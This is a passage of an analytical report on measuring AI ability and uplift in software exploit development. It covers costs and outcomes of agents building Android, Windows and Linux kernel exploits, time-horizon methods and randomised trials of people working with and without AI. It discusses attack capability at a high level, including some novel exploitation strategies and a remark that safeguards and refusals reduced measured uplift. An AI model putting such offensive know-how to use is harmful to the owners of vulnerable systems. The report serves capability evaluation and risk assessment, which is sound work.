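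For each of the 152 flaws, the agent received the patch but no input that triggers the flaw. If the agent reproduced the flaw on a virtual phone, the same session continued with an instruction to build an exploit that takes full control of the phone. Shehada and Qian gave the agent no advice on technique and no web access. A program then tested the finished exploit on a fresh virtual phone that the agent couldn't inspect.

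The table regroups their costs by stage.

| Stage | Flaws at the start | Flaws at the end | Model cost | Share | Cost for the 17 successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and target selection | 10,301 | 152 | $1,164 | 4% | – |
| Reproduction | 152 | 38 | $1,129 | 4% | $154 |
| Exploit building | 38 | 17 | $26,477 | 92% | $6,333 |
| Total | | | $28,770 | 100% | $6,488 |

Screening cost about 11 cents, reproduction about $7 and exploit building about $700 for each flaw that entered the respective stage. The median successful run cost $321 from the start of reproduction. The average across the 17 exploits was higher, at $1,692 each, because it includes the money spent on failures.

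These charges are for using the model and exclude the servers and the time Shehada and Qian spent designing the pipeline. That kind of specialist labour matters most in an estimate of uplift.

The 4% share for screening depends heavily on Shehada and Qian's starting list, which contained only flaws with an official public identifier. They estimate that putting all of the more than 200,000 changes developers made to Linux in the same period through the first stage of screening would have cost $14,960 instead of $749. Screening would then have made up 36% of the total cost if the wider search had found no more candidates. It would probably have found some, and the cost of reproducing and exploiting each one would have lowered that share.

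### The effect of the spending limit

Sixteen of the 21 unsuccessful runs ended because they reached the $1,250 spending limit. Together they must have cost about $20,000, or 70% of the project's total spending. In the other five, the agent gave up after spending an average of roughly $140.

The limit therefore determined most of the total cost, but it had less effect on each stage's share of it. With a limit of $2,500 and no further successes, exploit building would have made up 95% of the total. With a limit of $625, it would have made up about 88%, or slightly less if the lower limit had also cut off some of the successful runs. For the 17 successes alone, excluding screening costs, exploit building made up 98%.

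The cost per exploit is more sensitive to the limit. If doubling the limit had produced no more exploits, that cost would have risen from $1,692 to about $2,870. Shehada and Qian expect a higher limit would have produced more exploits, which would have offset some of that increase.

Reproducing a flaw was cheap, but the cost was a good predictor of whether the agent would later exploit it. Flaws that later yielded an exploit had cost a median of $6.45 to reproduce, compared with $14.21 for the others. The agent exploited 16 of the 24 flaws that cost $12 or less to reproduce, but only one of the 14 that cost more. The $12 threshold fits these particular results, so a new set of flaws would probably show a weaker pattern.

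Shehada and Qian suggest that some flaws, such as those that depend on precise timing, are hard both to trigger and to exploit. If so, a model's effort on an early step may be a better guide to where it will struggle than the hours a specialist would need.

### Where the runs stopped

Nineteen of the 38 runs reached no milestone after reproduction. In 14 of them, the agent ran out of money before it gained full control of the phone, and in the other five it gave up. In two more runs, the agent gained full control during development but ran out of money before it passed the independent test.

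That milestone understates how far many of the 19 got. In most of the runs that exhausted their budget, the agent had built partial primitives, but these worked only with debugging aids that a victim's phone wouldn't provide. The agent spent the rest of its money trying to work without those aids.

These failures are unclear evidence for the prediction, based on Heelan's conditions, that AI will find reliability work harder than mitigation bypass. Making an exploit work without debugging aids is part of reliability work, but the aids did two different jobs. Some paused an operation so that the agent could get the timing right. Others revealed memory addresses that change every time the phone starts, and an exploit that can't find those addresses for itself has failed at mitigation bypass. Shehada and Qian don't break the failures down by type of aid.

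In the five runs where the agent gave up, it had found specific obstacles, such as a flaw that could corrupt only unused padding. The agent may have been right that these flaws were unexploitable, in which case giving up was good triage. Giving up also cost less than continuing to the limit.

### Flaws that people had already exploited

Ten of the 38 flaws had a published exploit before the experiment. The agent exploited seven of these ten (70%) and ten of the other 28 (36%). It tended to succeed where people had already succeeded, although with so few flaws the difference could be chance. Of the seven flaws it exploited that had published exploits, six date from 2026, which makes it less likely that the model had memorised those exploits.

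This is some evidence that people and AI find the same flaws difficult, but it doesn't show that they find the same steps difficult. A flaw that gives an attacker a lot of control from the start is easier for everyone to exploit.

The agent ran out of money on all three flaws it failed to exploit, and each time it already had most of an exploit. One exploit worked while a debugging tool paused part of the system, but without the tool the agent couldn't get the timing right. Another took full control when the agent started it from a developer's command line, but failed when run as an app because the phone's memory was arranged differently. The third took control of the development phone but damaged other memory in the process, and the system stalled before the exploit finished.

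Shehada and Qian think the agent may not know some of the techniques people use for timing problems. They also point out that agents make different decisions from run to run, so another attempt at the same flaws might have succeeded.

### Reliability and new kernel versions

Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 verified exploits ten times on fresh virtual phones. Seven worked every time, and 15 worked at least eight times. Twelve of the 17 were that reliable from the start. The agent worked further on the other five, at a total cost of $606, and brought three of them up to at least eight successes in ten. Improving one of the five from four successes in ten to ten cost $7.76. Another cost $305 and still worked only three times in ten.

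Reliability work accounts for more of an AI project's cost than the 2% that the $606 represents. An exploit had to work on a clean phone without debugging aids to count as a success, so much of the reliability work came under exploit building. An exploit that worked in all ten trials could also plausibly have a true success rate as low as 72%.

Reliability depended mainly on whether the exploit needed precise timing and whether it could safely retry after a failed attempt. A human developer exploiting the same flaws would face both problems.

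Results on virtual phones did not reliably predict results on real ones. The least reliable exploit, which had worked in one of ten virtual trials, succeeded on both the Pixel 9 and the Pixel 10. Another, which had worked in all ten, failed on the Pixel 9 under two versions of Android because the timing was different. The agent could adapt each exploit to the real phone first, so the two tests aren't equivalent. Still, Heelan's case for AI in exploit development relies on agents being able to rehearse on a copy of the target, and a copy is less useful if its timing differs from the target's.

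Moving an exploit to another kernel version was usually cheap. The agent adapted each of the 17 exploits to the newest vulnerable version on the same kernel branch, then to a neighbouring branch, and succeeded all 34 times. The median cost was $11.59 on the same branch and $32.51 on the neighbouring one. By comparison, the developer of the 2022 kCTF exploit needed five days to get a working local version running on Google's servers.

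Some cases cost much more than the medians. Six of the moves to a neighbouring branch cost more than $290 each, usually because the new version lacked something the exploit had relied on. The most expensive cost $838, more than twice the median cost of a successful exploit in the main experiment.

For one flaw, the two planned targets were the same kernel, so the agent accidentally did the same job twice. It cost $11.59 one time and $32.51 the other, which are also the two medians. Since the cost of identical work varied almost threefold, the cost of a single run is weak evidence of how hard a flaw is. Shares that combine dozens of runs are more reliable.

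### Human-costly work that proved cheap

Screening is the clearest example of work that would take people a long time but costs little to do with the model. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,233 patches would need about 206 hours, which would cost roughly $22,000 at the salary and overheads that Ablon and Bogart assumed. Screening them with the model cost $749. Human records mostly leave out rejected flaws, so weights based on those records would miss most of this saving.

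Three quarters of the flaws that passed the model's screening could not go on to exploit building, mostly because of permissions that its final check should have caught. These errors hardly mattered because a failed reproduction cost less than $4 on average. At that price, more careful triage may not be worth paying for.

Wrongly discarding a usable flaw would be a worse mistake, and it is harder to detect. In a separate comparison, an agent assessed 25 randomly chosen flaws without the filters and judged two (8%) worth trying, while the filters passed only 1.5%. Either the agent's assessment was too generous or the filters discarded some usable flaws, but a sample of 25 is too small to tell.

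Working without source code is another skill that few people have, and it takes them a long time. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February. Each model had three runs per flaw and received the compiled program from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice.

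Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, for a total of about $2,200. It turned eight of them into full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

Building exploits therefore took 86% to 88% of the Windows costs, depending on whether the $15,700 includes the cost of the crashes. The comparable share for Android, without screening, was 96%. Reproduction took a larger share on Windows, perhaps because the model first had to work out from compiled code what the patch had changed.

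Xiao and colleagues also gave the models 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, this time with the patch in source code. Mythos Preview reproduced 14 of them (78%), compared with 86% on Windows. Its success rate was therefore no lower on Windows, even though it lacked source code there, which the researchers consider a substantial extra difficulty. The comparison is rough because the flaws and software also differed.

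The models differed much more in building exploits than in crashing Windows. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 flaws but completed no exploits. In several runs it had the necessary primitives and addresses but couldn't combine them into an attack. A time sheet with one row for primitives and another for mitigation bypass could easily miss a weakness in combining the two.

Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and Xiao and colleagues say these ratings reflect the abilities of human researchers. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and with five of the other seven. It also built a full exploit for a flaw in the lowest category. The ratings didn't predict which flaws it could use to crash Windows. They may have been better at predicting which ones it could fully exploit,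 since a crash is only an early step.

An earlier Anthropic test on Linux had a similar cost. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Mythos Preview judged 40 of 100 known flaws potentially exploitable and built exploits for more than half of those 40. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Companies charge different prices for their models, so a gap of a few hundred dollars between these projects and the Android one means little.

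### Two days on one defence

The agents in these projects worked without expert advice, so the results can't show where such advice would have helped most. In one such project at Arizona State University, described in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI to look for flaws in several systems and found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel. They turned one of the flaws into an exploit that won $10,000 from Google's kernelCTF programme. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for the kernel work.

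Automated testing had missed the flaw for more than four years because it appears only when two operations in different parts of the code overlap with specific timing. The crash report didn't make the cause obvious, and the crash couldn't be reproduced reliably. The agent formed a theory of the cause and wrote a program to test it. After many failures, it finished the triage within several hours and without human effort.

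The next obstacle was a check in the kernel that stopped the attacking program as soon as the flaw took effect. The agent tried for two days to get around it and failed. A human expert then studied the code and realised that an unrelated part of the kernel could provide the delay the exploit needed. With that idea, the agent completed the exploit on a version of Linux with its main defences switched on.

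Bajaj and colleagues also gave the agent a collection of public and private techniques and corrected it when it chose unsuitable building blocks. The agent had to see a well-known technique fail before discovering that it didn't fit, whereas a trained expert could rule it out beforehand.

The defence was the agent's hardest step in this project by every measure, because the agent failed there, lost the most time there and needed a human to continue. Bajaj and colleagues don't give the expert's hours, so it is unclear whether the defence was also the longest step for a person. If the expert had the idea within an hour, and a specialist would have needed a week to explain the crash during triage, weighting the steps by human hours would rank triage above the defence, even though the defence was harder for the agent.

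The case also qualifies Nebelwelt's argument that patient agents make tedious defences useless. Patience helps if each attempt has some chance of working, but here the agent was missing an idea and didn't find it in two days of further attempts.

One exploit is not enough to tell how often agents need this kind of help. Nobody repeated the work without the expert, so it is also unknown whether the agent would have found the idea on a second run. Successful, prize-winning exploits are also more likely to be published than ones that an agent abandoned or finished without difficulty.

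Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a well-defended Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. This fits the results for Opus 4.6, which built no exploits in ExploitGym with the defences on. But the conclusion is too strong for AI in general, because Shehada and Qian's agents, running a newer model, built 17 kernel exploits against Android's normal defences without hints. However, timing problems like those that made the Arizona State flaw difficult also stopped several of these agents.

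### New techniques in the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated system that finds flaws in the Linux kernel, exploits them and writes patches. In one run, it dealt with 948 flaws that would let an attacker with limited access take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*.

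That is less than the $1,692 per exploit in the Android project, even though OpenAI's system also had to discover the flaws. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it at first offered only to selected customers. Shehada and Qian used a model that anyone could buy access to, and their exploits had to start from inside Android's app sandbox.

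Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system exploited 948 of the 1,724 flaws it identified, or 55%, and that its exploits included at least ten previously unknown techniques. These techniques are evidence against the view of the researcher Ptacek quotes, who expected AI exploits to be variations on well-documented themes. The report doesn't show how much they mattered, because several exploits can share one technique and some of the 948 flaws might also have been exploitable by familiar means. Shehada and Qian note that OpenAI released no technical details that would help settle this.

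Shehada and Qian's own analysis of the 17 Android exploits is easier to assess. The agents relied mostly on established methods, but Shehada and Qian also found two strategies and three techniques that appear to be new. Developers usually find the memory addresses they need before they disable a system's protections. In five of the exploits, the agent disabled a central protection first, which gave it access to tools that revealed the remaining addresses. An estimate of effort based on the usual order would assign hours to an address search that these exploits made largely unnecessary.

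## Comparisons of human solving time with AI success

The Android and Windows projects recorded the resources the AI used at each stage, but nobody timed specialists on the same work. Time-horizon studies report both human times and AI results, but only for whole tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the method in 2025, and other groups have since applied it to security. These studies are the main statistical evidence that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI.

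### From a success curve to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and each AI agent attempted every task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

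*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. These times are how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

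### Whose time counts

Kwa and colleagues averaged only the times of successful human attempts. In the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so the averages leave out the other 272. Omitting them probably understates how long the hardest tasks take people, as with BUSBY's abandoned exploits.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges an error in the other direction, since its times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

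The gap between specialists and newcomers could be even larger in exploit development, since a V8 specialist may be able to reuse primitives from earlier projects. A newcomer would spend far longer on primitives but might wait just as long for reliability tests. The longest step could therefore differ between the two, and an evaluator would have to choose whose ranking to compare with the AI's.

The choice of human baseline has already had a large effect on results in security. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Many of the human times were those of the fastest team in a competition, and Peters agreed that this could help explain the low result.

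By early 2026, a follow-up study put the best models at about three hours of human solving time, roughly 30 times the earlier estimate. At the rate of progress that study measured, the eight months or so between the estimates would account for only about a threefold increase. Most of the rest probably came from changes in the method, including changes to the human times.

### The security studies

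AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to tasks such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task and reports 80% horizons. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

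AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. It still measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, because it considers this more objective than other measures.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. If a model solves every long task, the results can't show whether longer tasks are harder for it. METR has a similar problem and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

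An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded only 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, even with up to 50 million tokens. AISI assigns these levels by how much security knowledge a task requires. The tasks that require the most knowledge may therefore not take the longest, and knowledge may affect the AI's success more than time does. The comparison is loose because the model was an older version and the two sets of tasks may differ.

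AISI also simulates longer attacks, but had too few simulations to calculate horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on AISI's simulated 20-hour network attack, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The three-hour estimate comes from the AI safety group Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

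More tokens may not explain the whole increase. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that the larger figure came from rerunning the tasks the model had failed, which also gave the model a second attempt at each of them. If *β* is 1 and the attempts are independent, a second attempt alone would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so the real effect was probably much smaller. Rerunning the failed tasks with the original two million tokens would have measured the effect of the second attempt.

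The same summary gives the range of human times for each of the seven benchmarks that Lyptus combined.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning plain English into terminal commands | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Beginners' security challenges | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU-CTF | Student competition challenges | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
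| CyBench | Professional competition challenges | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Known flaws in real web applications | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Triggering known memory flaws | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The shortest tasks are terminal commands, while CyberGym's tasks all involve reproduction and take people at least 2.8 hours. If an AI does better on the commands, the cause could be that the tasks are shorter or that they require a different kind of skill. None of the seven benchmarks specifically tests mitigation bypass or reliability work, so the three-hour horizon can't be applied directly to those steps.

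Security tasks with a clear goal are also easier for AI than long operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrow tasks, including vulnerability research and exploitation, but completed none of the longer attack scenarios. It did worse when a task needed prolonged coordination or decisions under time pressure.

### How closely AI success follows human time

Human solving time and AI success were strongly related across METR's original tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared the logarithm of human time with each task's average success rate across all models and found an R² of 0.83, so human time on this scale accounted for 83% of the variation in those averages.

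Human solving time is a much weaker predictor of whether a single model will succeed at a single task. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks of equal human length differ in ways that affect AI success. They used data from 26 models and 228 tasks. If human time alone determined a model's chance of success on a task, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

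Nguyen and Fithian also replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Human time was a good predictor of difficulty for AI overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one.

The steps in one exploit differ much less in length than METR's tasks do. In the invented time sheet for the document viewer, the longest step took seven times as long as the shortest, while METR's longest task took more than 100,000 times as long as its shortest. Even if human solving time predicts AI success well across METR's tasks, it may be nearly useless for predicting which steps of a single exploit are hardest for AI.

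By a rough calculation, narrowing the range of human times from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of seven would reduce an R² of 0.83 to about 0.12. This assumes that the times are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and that the slope of the relationship and the scatter around it stay the same. Even if METR's relationship held for the steps of an exploit, the human time for each step would therefore explain little about which step is hardest for the AI.

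#### What the curve leaves unexplained

A *residual* is the difference between an AI's success on a task and the success that the curve predicts from human time. Residuals grouped by skill would be more useful than doubling times for testing transfer. For example, if AI consistently did worse on memory exploitation than on web attacks that take humans just as long, that would show that human time understates the difficulty of memory exploitation for AI.

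AISI's narrow tasks include exploitation, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography, but it groups its results by difficulty instead of by skill. Lyptus has released its data, and four of its benchmarks include tasks that take people three to four and a half hours. A researcher could use the data to check whether a model does equally well on tasks of that length involving competition challenges, web flaws and memory flaws.

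Kwa and colleagues published one such comparison, although it concerns the conditions of a task rather than the skill it requires. They scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks that take humans equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. In the transcripts, agents also struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information.

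This fits the prediction from Heelan's conditions that AI will have more trouble with triage and reliability work than with steps a program can check quickly. But Kwa and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and later agents may do better.

Outside software, human solving time is sometimes a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between the two in video understanding. They also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which found a weak relationship across a wide range of text-based work tasks. AI success rates for most of those tasks were between 44% and 67%. Exploit development is closer to METR's software tasks, so a stronger relationship is plausible for it.

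### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why AI does worse on longer tasks. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon *h* is then a half-life, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 25% for a four-hour task and about 6% for an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

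Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. It doesn't matter how someone divides the task, because the chance of completing any part depends only on how long that part takes a human.

If the half-life model applied to the steps of an exploit, transfer would be at its strictest, and the AI would always be most likely to fail at the step that takes a specialist longest. The invented document-viewer exploit takes a specialist 80 hours, so an AI with an 80-hour half-life would complete it half the time. It would have a 97% chance of completing the four hours of triage and a 78% chance of completing the 28 hours of mitigation bypass.

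The curve that supports Ord's model doesn't test this consequence, because each point on it is a different task. Ord recognized part of the problem, noting that some tasks may be inherently easier per minute than others. Mixing easier and harder tasks would make the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that an AI agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that every model's estimated failure rate fell as the task went on. Ord found the consistency of this result convincing.

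*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an AI has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gives 72% success after one hour would give only 7% after eight. The AI therefore seems to fail less often as it goes on, even though its failure rate is constant within every task, because the easier tasks account for most of the successes at longer lengths.

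Zhao proves that many of METR's curves are equally consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Researchers can use repeated runs of the same tasks to estimate how much of a curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. For example, an AI might succeed half the time on two-hour tasks. If two runs at the same task both succeed nearly half the time, the AI can nearly always do some of the tasks and almost never do others. If both succeed only a quarter of the time, the tasks are probably about equally hard for it.

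When Zhao applied this to METR's data, there was no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, the results suggested that the rate rises. That interpretation depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length. The result could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time from one task to the next, while the failure rate stays constant during each task.

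*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured agents' reliability at each step of business decision-making, also found that their failure rate rises as they go on. If the same is true of exploit development, reliability work would be harder for AI than expected from the hours humans spend on it, simply because it usually comes last. An evaluator who weighted the steps by human hours would miss this, because those weights don't depend on the order of the steps.

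The choice between these curves matters much less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that models ranked in nearly the same order under Ord's curve and METR's on a set of mathematical puzzles. The paper treats horizons as summaries of results on a particular benchmark, not as measurements of how AI solves problems. An evaluator can therefore use a horizon to track progress without knowing which parts of a task cause the failures.

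### A correlation across exploits but not across steps

Human time can predict AI success perfectly across whole exploits but still be wrong about which step within each one is hardest for the AI. The next table gives invented figures for the human hours and the AI's chance of success at each step of three exploits. The AI completes an exploit only if it succeeds at all three steps, and the chances are independent.

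| Exploit | Primitive construction | Mitigation bypass | Reliability work | Total human hours | AI completes the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | 3 hours, 90% | 6 hours, 95% | 1 hour, 80% | 10 | 68% |
| Medium program | 12 hours, 80% | 24 hours, 90% | 4 hours, 60% | 40 | 43% |
| Large program | 48 hours, 70% | 96 hours, 85% | 16 hours, 30% | 160 | 18% |

Across the three exploits, the AI's success rate falls by about 25 percentage points each time human solving time quadruples. A time-horizon analysis would fit these results very well and give a 50% horizon of about 28 hours.

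Within each exploit, the order of the AI's success rates is the reverse of what transfer predicts. Mitigation bypass takes the specialist longest (96 hours), but the AI succeeds at it most often (85% of the time). Reliability work takes the least time (16 hours), and the AI succeeds at it least often (30% of the time). Applying the 28-hour horizon to single steps would wrongly suggest that the AI fails at the bypass and succeeds at the reliability work.

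Human solving time can track AI difficulty across exploits but not across the steps of one exploit, because the two patterns have different causes. A larger program makes every step longer for people and harder for AI, which produces the correlation across exploits. Within one exploit, the bypass step might take people longest because they have to read a lot of unfamiliar code, which AI does easily. Reliability work might take people little time but be hard for AI because it gets too little feedback. Assuming that a pattern between groups also holds within them is known as the ecological fallacy.

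Testing the pattern within exploits requires human solving times and AI results at several points in the same exploit. Zhao recommends a similar design for tasks in general, with agents repeatedly attempting shorter and longer versions of the same task. Measuring how long human specialists take to reach ExploitBench's tiers would supply most of the missing data.

The mistake could have serious consequences for anyone deciding what to monitor. If a new model never failed at mitigation bypass, which takes up 60% of the human hours in the table, its success rate on the large program would rise only from 18% to 21%. If it instead never failed at reliability work, which takes up 10% of the hours, its success rate would rise to 60%.

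## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

Time horizons and benchmarks measure what AI can do alone, but many attackers would work with it. How much they gain depends partly on their own skill. Suppose an AI model succeeds at a step 60% of the time. A specialist who already succeeds 95% of the time has little to gain. A novice who would always fail without it could gain up to 60 percentage points, but will gain less if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

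A randomised trial directly measures how much AI helps people. Researchers choose at random who gets AI, so the two groups should be otherwise alike, and any difference in their results beyond chance comes from the AI. If the researchers also record how far each person gets, they can estimate which steps AI makes easier for people of a given skill level.

### RAND's trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a whole attack. Half of the participants could use 2025 AI models, including GPT-5,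 Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of AI's effects on whether participants completed a chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

These numbers are uncertain because the groups were small. If half of the 157 participants were novices and all of them attempted the easiest chain, each group had about 39 novices, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be roughly 20 points either way.

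The comparison between skill levels is even weaker. Suppose AI really raised completion from 30% to 48% for novices and from 60% to 65% for technical participants. A trial would need about 110 novices with AI and 110 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' gain. But to have the same chance of detecting that novices gained more than technical participants, it would need about 430 people in each of four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI).

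Technical participants may also have had less room to improve their completion rate on the easiest chain. AI can't raise that rate by helping people who would have finished without it, however much work it saves them. Completion times could show such savings. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't finish, and AI may have changed who finished.

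### Why novices gained most at the start

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of helping equally with every task. If so, evaluators who weight the steps by human hours would overstate how much AI helped novices with the long later steps.

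But the same pattern could appear if AI helped equally throughout and most people never reached the later questions. The table shows an invented trial with 40 novices in each group and a chain of four questions. Without AI, 30% of the people who reach a question answer it. AI raises this to 45% on every question in one version of the trial, and only on the first question in the other.

| Expected number who answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
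|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AI helps on every question | 18 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| AI helps only on question 1 | 18 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

In both cases the largest gain is on question 1, where six more people succeed. By question 4, the two cases differ by only about one person, so a trial of this size would be too small to distinguish them. Low completion rates caused the same problem in a biology trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of participants with AI completed the full laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so the difference was between about four people and about five.

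Comparing only the people who reach a later question can mislead, because AI affects who gets that far and the two groups are no longer randomly assigned. Suppose ten experienced people in each group solve question 1, and ten beginners also solve it in the group with AI. On question 2, AI raises the success rate from 60% to 70% for experienced people and from 20% to 30% for beginners. The average among those who reach question 2 is then 50% with AI and 60% without it, so AI appears to do harm even though it helps both experienced people and beginners. Researchers could avoid this by starting some people at question 2, with question 1 already solved for them, and randomly assigning who gets AI.

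Refusals may also have contributed. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. If the models refused more often when people asked for help with an actual exploit than when they asked for background, the later steps would show less uplift even if the models could do them well. The trial measured the models with their safeguards on. That is the right test of those products, but it may underestimate what an attacker could do with a model that has no safeguards.

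### Reverse engineering with and without AI

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at one part of the work, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. This is a large part of understanding a flaw in commercial software. The participants were 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts in reverse engineering. Each person analysed two small programs, with AI for one of them, chosen at random. They could read any part of a program without first finishing another.

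Participants explained in writing how an attacker could obtain a secret from each program. The researchers scored these explanations against a checklist and divided the score by the minutes spent. With AI, novices' scores per minute rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' scores per minute didn't change significantly.

AI's usefulness depended on the type of function (a named block of code that does one job). The programs contained 13 functions that implement standard, publicly documented methods, such as common forms of encryption and compression. AI suggested an accurate name for 85% of these, and people for 66%. For the other functions, AI's names were accurate 57% of the time and people's 65%, a difference that could easily be chance.

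Experts with AI spent much less time on four of the standard functions but were at least 314% slower on two custom ones. Basque and colleagues give the saving on the standard functions as up to 2.4 times in one place and at least 248% in another, so its size is unclear. Only about a dozen experts had AI for each program, but these savings and losses would explain why their overall rate hardly changed.

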